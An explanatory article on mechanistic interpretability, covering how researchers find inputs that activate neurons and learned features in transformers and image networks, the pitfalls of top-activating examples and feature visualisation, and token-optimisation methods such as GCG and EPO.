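# How researchers find the inputs that activate a node in a neural network and trace circuits between nodes

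## Nodes in a transformer and the two questions asked of them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the program's outputs fit the training data. Between input and output, the program computes many intermediate numbers. Anyone who has the weights can record and overwrite these numbers while the program runs, but the numbers are not labelled with what they represent. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what they represent. Much of its work is finding out what activates a given unit and how units affect one another.

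"Node" here means any unit whose activity a researcher can record and change. A node's activation is the number, or list of numbers, that it produces on a given input. Most current research concerns transformers, the design used in today's large language models. Following one short prompt through a transformer is the easiest way to see which nodes it contains.

### From tokens to logits

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) study how Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weights language model from Meta, makes verbs agree with their subjects. They use unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". A correct next word is "does", because the subject, "athlete", is singular. "Do" would agree with "managers", which is closer to the missing verb.

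The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. If each word here is one token, there are six. A lookup table then turns each token into an embedding, a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that the model learned in training. At this stage the vector for "like" is the same as it would be in any other sentence, so it contains nothing about athletes or managers.

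Each position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream, which starts as that position's embedding. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all the layers exchange information through it.

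A layer begins with a set of attention heads, the only components that carry information from one position to another. For the position of "like", a head computes a weight for every position up to and including that one, and these weights sum to one. It multiplies the stream at each of those positions by a fixed matrix, then adds the weighted sum of the results to the stream at "like". Different matrices determine where a head takes information from and what it copies. In the example sentence, one head or a chain of heads must bring the fact that "athlete" is singular to the last position.

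The second half of the layer is the MLP block (for "multi-layer perceptron", also called the feed-forward layer), which works on each position separately. Its hidden units are the neurons, and a block typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) examined a 16-layer model, small by present standards, with 1,024 entries in its stream and 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 neurons in total.

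After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function converts the full set of logits into probabilities. Arora and colleagues measure the model's grammar by subtracting the logit of "do" from the logit of "does". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that each logit is a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for every head and MLP block. This follows because the final vector is itself a sum and the last step only multiplies it by a matrix.

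A node can be an input token, an attention head, a neuron, a logit or a learned feature. Learned features are the units of a second model that researchers train on the activations of the first. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, which is useful for describing what caused what.

### What one neuron computes

Let x be the residual-stream vector at some position when it reaches an MLP block. A neuron in that block has a list of input weights, w, one for each entry of x. Its activation n is

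n = g(x · w)

The dot product x · w is a weighted sum: multiply each entry of x by its weight and add up the results. The function g is a simple nonlinearity. In the model that Geva and colleagues examined it is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron stays at zero unless x points at least partly in the direction of w. (Some models also add a constant inside g.)

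The neuron also has a list of output weights, v, and adds n × v to the residual stream. Because v is fixed after training, the neuron can only move the stream along one line, and the input determines how far. The block's output is the sum of what all its neurons add. Geva and colleagues compare this arrangement to a key-value memory, in which w matches a pattern in the text and v is the content that the match retrieves. For one neuron in the sixth layer, the texts with the highest activations were about the military and ended in "base" or "bases".

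Llama 3 and other newer models compute two dot products per neuron, pass one through g, and multiply the result by the other, so an activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A negative activation pushes the stream in the direction opposite to v, so the two signs, or poles, of a single neuron may need separate descriptions.

### Which inputs, and which causes

Researchers ask two questions about a node, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is which inputs activate the node, out of all the text the model could receive. The second is which earlier nodes caused it to activate on one particular input.

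The arithmetic shows why. Since x is a sum, the quantity that determines the neuron's activation splits into the same parts:

x · w = (embedding · w) + (outputs of earlier heads · w) + (outputs of earlier MLP neurons · w)

The split is exact if one holds fixed a rescaling that transformers apply to x before each block. Suppose a neuron fires on city names. "Lisbon" is nearly always a city, so its embedding alone might contribute 5 to the sum, with the heads adding 1. "Phoenix" can also mean a bird, so in "They flew to Phoenix" its embedding might contribute only 1, while a head that copies information from "flew to" contributes 5. The sum is 6 in both cases, so the activation is the same. A list of the inputs that activate this neuron would include both sentences under "city names", but it wouldn't show that most of the sum came from the token's embedding in one and from an attention head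 in the other.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, found cases of this kind in GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model. They looked for neurons whose output weights raise the logit of one particular token, collected the 20 texts out of 10,000 that activated each neuron most, and then took the dot product of every earlier head's output with the neuron's input weights. For a neuron that promotes the word "number", they found one head that activates it in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another that activates it in phrases such as "mobile number" and "passport number". Not every head has such distinct contexts. When GPT-4 wrote a description of each head's contexts and used it to predict whether the head would be active on new texts, the average score was 0.575, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

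A neuron's layer also seems to affect which texts activate it most. In the lower layers of their model, Geva and colleagues found mostly neurons whose top texts shared a surface pattern, often the same last word. In the upper layers, they found more neurons whose top texts shared a topic without sharing words. This is roughly what we would expect if the token itself accounts for more of the activation in early layers and the attention heads account for more of it in later ones, though the texts alone cannot prove it.

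They cannot prove it because a record of activations yields only correlations. If a neuron is active on every text about football, it may respond to the subject, to the word "goal" or to the prose style of match reports. If two neurons are always active together, one may activate the other, or both may depend on a third. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to explanations based on top-activating examples, the dataset inputs on which a node's activation is highest. To establish a cause, researchers change one thing and observe the effect. Geva and colleagues did this on a modest scale. For 1,600 neurons, they deleted the first, the last or a random token from each of the top 50 texts. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers. Neural networks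 suit such experiments unusually well because a researcher can repeat a run exactly and change only one node.

Many methods replace the experiment with a gradient. The gradient of a quantity is the list of rates at which it changes when each of its inputs changes very slightly. If the gradient of the "does" logit with respect to a neuron's activation is 0.5, raising that activation by 0.1 raises the logit by about 0.05. Software can compute the gradient for every node in a single backward pass through the network, whereas altering the nodes one at a time takes a separate run for each. However, a gradient is accurate only near the current values. A ReLU neuron whose weighted sum is well below zero has a gradient of zero with respect to its inputs, so they appear not to matter, but a large enough change in them would switch the neuron on.

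### "Zoom In" and the first circuits

Both questions are older than language models. In 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues, who worked on image models, published an early version of activation maximisation, which computes an input that makes a unit's activation as high as possible. These methods improved over the next decade and produced many pictures of what individual neurons respond to, but they did not show how the network computes those responses.

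In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed to find that out from the weights. They made three claims, which they called speculative. The first is that networks contain features, meaning neurons or combinations of neurons that respond to some describable property of the input. The second is that the weights connect features into circuits. A circuit, in their sense, is a subgraph of the network, meaning a set of nodes and the weighted connections, or edges, between them. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Their evidence for this last claim was only anecdotal, mainly a few simple features that recurred in several image models.

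Their clearest example comes from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its early layers contains neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each neuron to a different orientation. An even earlier layer contains cruder curve detectors. The network applies every neuron at many places in the image, so the connection between an earlier detector and a later one is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position. When Olah and colleagues plotted the grid for two detectors of the same orientation, the positive weights lay along an arc with the shape of the curve itself, and the weights around it were zero or slightly negative. When the earlier detector had the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc were negative. One can tell from the weights alone that the later neuron fires when short pieces of curve, each with a suitable orientation,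 line up along a longer one.

The dog-head circuit spans four layers. One group of neurons responds to parts of a left-facing dog head, and a mirrored group responds to parts of a right-facing one. The two groups inhibit each other. Later neurons receive positive input from both groups, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces.

The curve circuit has the better defence against the concern that people are just reading neat explanations into such plots. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, following the procedure they had read from InceptionV1, and the resulting neurons approximated the originals over a range of radii and orientations. This is good evidence that the procedure is enough to detect curves much as InceptionV1 does. It does not show what the many smaller weights contribute, and Olah and colleagues allow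 that some rare second kind of image might also activate these neurons.

InceptionV1 also contained polysemantic nodes, which fit the programme badly because each responds to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. Olah and colleagues introduced the term after they found a neuron that detected cars, followed by a layer that spread the same information over neurons that mostly detected dogs.

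Reading circuits from weights is harder in a transformer. In InceptionV1 a neuron takes its input from the layer before it, whereas a transformer's residual stream connects every layer to all later ones. Elhage and colleagues note that one can still calculate a "virtual weight" between any two neurons by taking the dot product of the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights. But there are a great many such pairs, and they all share the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the preceding layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about 100 to one. Elhage and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and reported much less success with MLP neurons. Attention heads make the problem harder because their weights over positions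 depend on the prompt. A virtual weight shows that one neuron could influence another, but not whether it did so on a particular sentence, because that also depends on how active the earlier neuron was and where the heads carried its output. Arora and colleagues therefore let both the nodes and the edges of a circuit vary with the input.

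## Searching a dataset for the inputs that activate a node most

The simplest way to find the inputs that activate a node is to run a large amount of text through the model and record where the node activates. This requires only the recorded activations and works for any node whose activation is a single number. Most descriptions of neurons and learned features start from such a search, so its errors carry over into much of the later work.

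### Collecting the passages

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Cut a corpus into passages of a fixed length and run each one through the model.
2. Record the node's activation at every token.
3. Rank the passages by the highest activation the node reaches anywhere in them and keep the top k, often 10 or 20. If the node's activation can be negative, keep the k lowest as well.
4. Highlight the tokens on which the node fires, since a passage can run to hundreds of tokens and the node may respond to only one.
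5. Add passages from lower in the activation range, and some on which the node does not fire at all.

The procedure varies between studies. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text through the model in passages of 256 tokens. For each learned feature, they showed 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to a second language model, which wrote a description. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top-activating examples per feature, plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. If a feature depends on text several paragraphs back, a 32-token excerpt will not include that text, and Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to describe such features poorly.

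A node that never fires in one search may also fire in another that uses a different corpus or passage length. Paulo and colleagues studied sparse autoencoders, the second models that most learned features come from. In a set with about 131,000 features per layer, an average of 15% never fired during the 10 million tokens. The share fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the autoencoders. It was 1% with 256-token passages from the Pile, a mixed corpus closer to the training data.

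The inputs at the top and bottom of the ranking can have little in common, so both are worth keeping. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes a neuron that reaches its highest values on speech verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", and its lowest on "is" and "are".

The 2026 paper records the neuron's weighted sum before the nonlinearity, so "is" and "are" merely switch this neuron off. In models such as Llama 3, however, a negative activation has its own effect. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) describes a neuron whose highest activations, around 2.7, occur on code and mathematical prose about minus signs and negation. Its lowest, down to -4.53, occur on phrases about time such as "it wasn't until 1817". A list of only the highest activations would leave out these negative ones, which are larger in magnitude.

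### Finding the words responsible

Much of the text in a top-activating passage is irrelevant to the node. Neo and colleagues shortened each neuron's top 20 prompts by deleting text from the front for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation. For a neuron that promotes the word "go", this reduced a full news article about a new ballpark in Oakland to "while baseball stadiums can come and".

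Neo and colleagues then discarded any prompt that was still longer than 100 tokens, which removes the cases where a neuron needs a long context. Some attention heads were active only when a phrase occurred twice. Their prompts stayed long even after shortening, presumably because both occurrences had to be kept, and GPT-4 sometimes misleadingly gave length as what these prompts had in common.

Cutting words from the front of a passage does not show which of the remaining words matter. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) went further and turned each neuron's top passages into a set of patterns that a program can check. They used a six-layer transformer with 3,072 neurons per layer, of a type designed to have fewer polysemantic neurons. For each neuron, they started from the 20 passages that activated it most.

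The method first finds the token with the highest activation in a passage. Starting from that token alone, it adds the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches half of its original value. It then replaces each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token. If the activation drops sharply, the replaced token was important. DistilBERT, a small language model, then suggests likely substitutes for each important token, and the method keeps the variants that still produce at least half the activation. This adds wordings that the original passages did not contain.

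Finally, the method merges the surviving patterns into a graph. Each path ends in a token on which the neuron fires and includes the context words required for it to fire, with placeholders where any word will do. To predict the neuron's activation on new text, a program checks whether the current token ends a path, then works backwards, comparing the preceding tokens with that path. One graph contains the word "except" preceded by any of several words, such as "everyone". Another has three disconnected parts, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on "a fun, over the top". Polysemantic neurons tend to have disconnected graphs like this.

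Foote and colleagues built each graph from 10 of the 20 passages and tested it on the other 10. They counted the neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted, and F1 combines the two into a score that is low if either is low. They compared the graphs with a table of every token that had activated the neuron, regardless of context, and with a second table that also required the five preceding tokens to match.

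| Method | Precision, first layer | Recall, first layer | F1, first layer | Precision, last layer | Recall, last layer | F1, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Token table | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Token table with context | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The graphs had the best F1 score in every layer, but in the last layer most of the firings they predicted did not happen. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to later neurons responding to more abstract things, which can be worded in many ways. Exact tokens describe these poorly, and ten passages are too few to cover them.

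Even the good scores in the first layer are probably inflated. The test passages came from the same top 20 as the training passages, so every one contained a strong activation, and Foote and colleagues calculated the statistics only on tokens where the neuron fired. The results provide little evidence about ordinary text, where the neuron usually doesn't fire, or about weaker activations.

The graphs are more convincing as a search tool. Foote and colleagues looked for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as a trigger, and found a neuron that responds to many unrelated tokens, as long as they belong to a repeated sequence. A person reading the neuron's top passages could easily have missed this, because the passages share no words or subject.

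### What the top 20 can hide

Suppose a neuron fires on 2,000 tokens in a corpus, 600 from legal text and 1,400 from recipes and sports reports. Its top 20 passages are all legal text, so a researcher labels it "legal text". The corpus contains 1,000 legal tokens, so the neuron fails to fire on 400 of them. As a detector of legal text, it has a precision of 600/2,000, or 30%, and a recall of 600/1,000, or 60%. The researcher can't work out either figure from the top 20 passages, because they cover only 1% of the firings and none of the 400 legal tokens the neuron missed.

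Many papers score the description as a predictor of the neuron, as Foote and colleagues did with their graphs. The two figures then swap names. Precision is 60%, because the neuron fires on that share of legal tokens, and recall is 30%, because legal text accounts for that share of its firings. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) uses the terms this way when it warns about descriptions that are too broad. In its example, a feature fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored high under a common method that gave little weight to uses of "stop" on which the feature does not fire.

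Sampling across the activation range exposes only one of the two errors. If the 600 legal tokens in the example also produce the 600 strongest activations, the top quartile of 500 tokens is entirely legal, the second contains 100 legal tokens, and the other two contain none. Five examples from each quartile would then give about six legal passages out of 20, which matches the correct share of 30%. But a sample of firings can't include the 400 legal tokens on which the neuron doesn't fire. To find those, the researcher has to collect legal text first and then check where the neuron fires.

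Random passages on which the feature is inactive don't help much either, because nearly all of them have nothing to do with the law and even a vague description will rule them out. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* therefore adds up to 50 harder counterexamples, which are passages where the feature under study is inactive but a feature with a similar output direction is active.

### The BERT illusion

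The best-known warning about top-activating examples concerns the choice of corpus. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an older transformer that reads a whole sentence at once. For each sentence, they took the last layer's vector at a special marker token. This vector has 768 entries and is often used as a summary of the sentence. The paper calls the entries neurons, but they are not hidden units of an MLP block, so "unit" is the safer word here.

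The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through the model, taken from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels. Among the Quora questions, the sentences that activated unit 221 most asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they were about people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labeled the unit with confidence.

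To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences. The annotators knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 units and in 14% of 29 random sets. Each unit had an average of about 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

The experiment also included 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all 768 entries that there is no reason to think the model uses. The annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets for these directions, about the same as for the units. This is arguably the more damaging result, because if almost any direction yields a convincing list, a convincing list is hardly evidence that the model uses the direction to represent anything.

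Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations for the illusion. First, the corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's vector space, so the most extreme sentences in a given direction come from a different region in each corpus. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to resemble one another. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another found 1.6. Unusual sentences also contribute. The most isolated 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of the top-ten places, but the illusion persisted without them.

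Some units do seem to track the same thing across corpora, but a list of ten sentences is a poor way to find these stable directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each of four corpora into five bands by activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from band to band. It did for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs within a single corpus, and for 1.9% in all four. Chance alone would produce about 1.7% in one corpus and far less in all four.

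The study is small and, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, reports no confidence intervals. It examined in detail only sentence vectors from the last layer. MLP neurons may be less prone to the problem than entries of a summary vector, because each neuron has its own nonlinearity and so is more reasonably treated as a separate unit, but the study does not test this.

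Neo and colleagues argue that their work may avoid the illusion. They chose neurons that promote one particular word, which should behave more consistently. Every set of top prompts they examined also came from at least two of the sources that make up the Pile. They concede that a neuron could still reach its maximum in only one kind of text, and that they did not study activations below the top range.

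### How well the remedies work

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing a proposed meaning on several corpora, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) repeats the advice, but it is harder to follow than it sounds. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues took learned features from two language models and scored their descriptions on the Pile, C4 (another collection of web text), Wikipedia and computer code. One score, detection, measures how well a language model can use a description to tell which passages activate the feature.

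The average detection score for the smaller model barely changed across the corpora, ranging from 0.655 to 0.688, but the scores of individual features changed a great deal. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. They treat values below 0.5 as poor. Across corpora, the correlation was 0.15 for one model and 0.41 for the other. When they drew a new random set of examples from the same corpus, it was 0.18 and 0.07. A new sample from the same corpus could therefore change the features' relative scores as much as a change of corpus did, or more.

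A description may fit a feature on one corpus and fail on another because the feature responds to different things in each, or just because of which examples were drawn. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws before interpreting any difference, and reporting the corpus, the sampling method and the number of draws. They used only 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens per corpus, about a thirtieth of the text that Paulo and colleagues used, and larger samples might give steadier scores.

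The evidence for sampling across the activation range is more encouraging, but mixed. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the top examples tends to produce concise descriptions that fit those examples but miss many of the other inputs that activate the node. Drawing equally from each tenth of the range can instead produce a description too broad to mean much. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) compared five methods of describing neurons in image models by having crowdworkers judge which images contained the described concept. The best method was the only one fitted to the whole range of activations, which the paper gives as the likely reason for its success. The methods also differed in other ways, so this result is suggestive rather than conclusive.

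Counterexamples have been the most effective way to expose wrong labels, at least in individual cases. One approach is to write new text that fits a label and see whether the feature fires. *SAEExplainer* (2026) did this for a feature labeled as instructions for web development, and the feature did not activate. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but it was triggered by the word "Hates" in film titles. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" that fires mainly after "cup of" or "drank" and does not respond to "coffee" on its own. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often labels are wrong.

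Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, ran a more systematic test with 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic script, and switching between them changes only the letters. Karne selected features of Gemma-3-27B, an open-weights model from Google, that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it and had labels naming a topic or meaning. These features failed to fire on the same content in Serbian up to four times as often as on an English rewording. They also failed to fire on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one.

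The first figure probably overstates the gap, because the selection favoured features that work in English and Russian. The comparison between the two scripts does not have that problem. In both cases the failure is in recall, and the labels give no sign of it.

In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) extends the concern to recent claims by the company Goodfire that neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. testingthewaters asks which texts those claims are based on and lists some worth testing, including gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. The post reports no experiments, but the question is fair because unexpected behaviour on unusual inputs is a large part of why people want to interpret these models.

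Even a large corpus may not contain the text that activates a node most. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tested 512 learned features with a model that generates text to activate a given direction. For 31% of the features, the best of eight generated texts produced a higher activation than anything in a 10-million-token corpus. For 11%, none of the eight texts activated the feature.

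## Constructing an input that maximises a node

A corpus search can only find text that somebody has already written. Researchers can instead compute an input. They start from something arbitrary, such as noise, and keep changing it in whatever way raises the node's activation. For image models, they call this feature visualisation. If a(x) is the node's activation on an input x, and P(x) is a penalty that grows as x becomes less natural, the aim is to find the x that maximises

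a(x) − λ × P(x)

The weight λ determines how much activation to give up for a more natural input. If λ is zero, only the activation counts.

### Gradient ascent on an image

For a network that classifies photographs, x is a list of pixel values, and the search usually starts from random noise. A forward pass computes the objective, and a backward pass computes its gradient with respect to every pixel while the network's weights stay fixed. The program changes each pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the objective, then repeats both passes until the activation levels off.

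With no penalty, the result tends to look like noise even when the activation is very high. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 entries. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1 and the gradient for a typical entry has a size of 0.01. Changing every entry by 0.01 in the helpful direction is barely visible, but it raises the activation by about 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 15. Neighbouring pixels would change together if an object were taking shape, but this increase doesn't require that. According to Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, an overview of the method, trained neurons often respond strongly to stripes and other patterns too fine for people to see, and much of the work on the method aims to remove them.

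Researchers usually constrain the image with a penalty, or regulariser. *SALVE* (2025), which applies the method to learned features of an image model, subtracts two penalties. One is the sum of the squared pixel values, which discourages extreme values. The other is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages fine patterns. *SALVE* also randomly transforms the image at every step, so a pattern remains only if it still activates the feature afterwards. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, lists shifting, rotating and scaling as common transformations. It also mentions the stronger constraint of searching only among images that a second, generative network can produce.

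Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found in *Feature Visualization* that fairly simple regularisers were enough to produce high-quality images, and that many of the remaining flaws were optimisation problems with standard solutions. They also optimised for diversity, producing several different images for one unit. This matters for polysemantic units, because a single image may show only one of the things that activate the unit.

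### Do the images help people understand a unit?

A regularised image is easier to look at, but it may not accurately show what the unit responds to. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by asking people to predict activations. Participants saw one set of images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and another that activated it least. In some trials the images were synthetic, made with the 2017 method, and in others they were photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more.

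In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, and they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A second group of 23 people, who saw only one reference image, scored 65% with synthetic images and 73% with photographs. People with experience of image networks did no better than people without it.

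Synthetic images therefore contain information about a unit, but less than the photographs a dataset search would return. The test favours photographs in one respect, because the images to be judged were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues chose photographs for this because people mostly need to understand how models handle natural inputs. They took these images from the extremes of each unit's activation range, so the scores don't show how well people would predict moderate activations.

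Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a visualisation can be completely unrelated to how a unit behaves on photographs. They took two units from the last layer of InceptionV1, one for feathers and one for donuts, and added a classifier that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one. The two kinds of image are easy to tell apart because gradient ascent starts from noise and never produces anything close to a photograph. They then built a new unit from two ReLU neurons, one that copies the feather unit and one that copies the donut unit. The classifier's output, multiplied by a large constant, pushes one of these neurons below zero, which switches it off. Only the feather neuron is active on photographs and only the donut neuron on synthetic images, so the new unit detects feathers but its visualisation shows a donut.

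When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa. A second version, in the network ResNet-50, needed no classifier. Optimised images activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until activation exceeds the highest level natural images had produced. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical and left accuracy unchanged.

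Few people have to worry that someone has tampered with their network, so the test on an unmodified InceptionV1 is more relevant. If the visualisation of a "cat" unit shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same earlier units as photographs of cats. Geirhos and colleagues measured this on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs from different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs from the same class. The visualisations' scores stayed around 0 through the first two-thirds of the network's layers and rose only in the last third, so the visualisations seem to activate the final units by a largely different route from photographs. The test covered only units in the last layer, where each unit has a known class.

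Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest values, and the inputs that produce them, does not guarantee a useful prediction of its value elsewhere unless the function is extremely simple. This result concerns the worst case, and the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured shows that people can often predict a good deal in practice. Still, Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to suggest hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside examples from a dataset.

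### Why text is harder

A pixel value can change by a small amount, such as from 0.50 to 0.51, but tokens are discrete. A small step along the gradient from the embedding of "cat" gives a vector that isn't the embedding of any token.

One solution is to optimise a mixture of tokens. A token can be written as a list with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, where its own entry is one and the rest are zero. Multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the token's embedding. If the entries can take any value, the input becomes continuous and gradient ascent works as it does on pixels.

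Converting the optimised vector back to text is difficult. *What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) adapted feature visualisation to BERT. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) cites it as showing that the activation can be low once the nearest real token replaces the optimised vector. *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) had more success with Gumbel-softmax, a technique that pulls the mixture of tokens towards a single token during the search. In a small model trained on both images and text, the resulting phrases activated neurons more than phrases found by a simple corpus search.

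In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues left the mixture unrounded and measured how close it came to a real word. Their input had one word position, between the special tokens that mark the start and end of a BERT input. They optimised 30,522 entries, one per vocabulary item, with 5,000 steps of gradient ascent and no penalty. They repeated this for 77 units in each of BERT's 12 layers. Each unit is an entry of a layer's output vector, as in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues.

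The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5. Baeumel and colleagues also tried every word in the vocabulary on each unit, and the best single word averaged only 1.28. But the optimised vectors didn't resemble words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word's embedding was 0.124, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. "Sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". Rounding each optimised vector to the nearest word wouldn't have helped either, since for 99.7% of the units that word was not the one that activated the unit most.

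Baeumel and colleagues take this as strong evidence that single units do not encode words. They acknowledge that the search may instead have found the textual equivalent of a noise image, which is a real possibility without a penalty. The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct.

The method worked better on groups of units. For each of 100 words, the researchers picked the 250 units that the word activated most, relative to each unit's maximum, and optimised their average activation. The nearest word to the result was the original word in 67% of cases. With groups of ten units, the nearest word was never the original. Because the researchers used the word to choose the units, this mostly shows that the method can recover a word from a large enough group of units that it strongly activates.

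### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

The other solution keeps the input as real tokens throughout and changes one at a time. Let g be the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at some position. Replacing a token there that has embedding e₁ with one that has embedding e₂ changes the activation by approximately

(e₂ − e₁) · g

One backward pass estimates how much swapping in each vocabulary token at each position would change the node's activation. Gradient estimates are less reliable for large changes such as swapping a whole token, so Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses them only to make a shortlist. It then runs the model on some of the shortlisted swaps and keeps the one that activates the node most. Used alone, GCG usually produces gibberish.

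Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which adds a penalty for unnatural text. The penalty is the prompt's average cross-entropy per token. A token's cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability a language model assigns it given the preceding tokens, so predictable text scores low. The average cross-entropy of 12-token pieces of the Pile has a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1.

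No single penalty weight suits every node, so EPO tries several at once. In their main experiments on Pythia-12B, an open language model, the researchers ran it as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens. Choose eight values of λ, spread between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, compute the gradient of the objective and shortlist the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt and swap one token in each copy for a token from the shortlist. This gives 256 candidates.
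4. Run the model on all of them. For each value of λ, keep the candidate with the highest activation minus λ times cross-entropy. The same candidate can win for several values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt and continue from that one, which helps the search escape from dead ends.

The result is a set of prompts along a trade-off curve, known as a Pareto frontier. No other prompt the search found is both more natural and more activating than a prompt on the curve. These are three of the prompts for a neuron in layer 12:

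| Prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 4.61 | 4.0 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 6.00 | 6.5 |
| WEabINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 6.78 | 9.6 |

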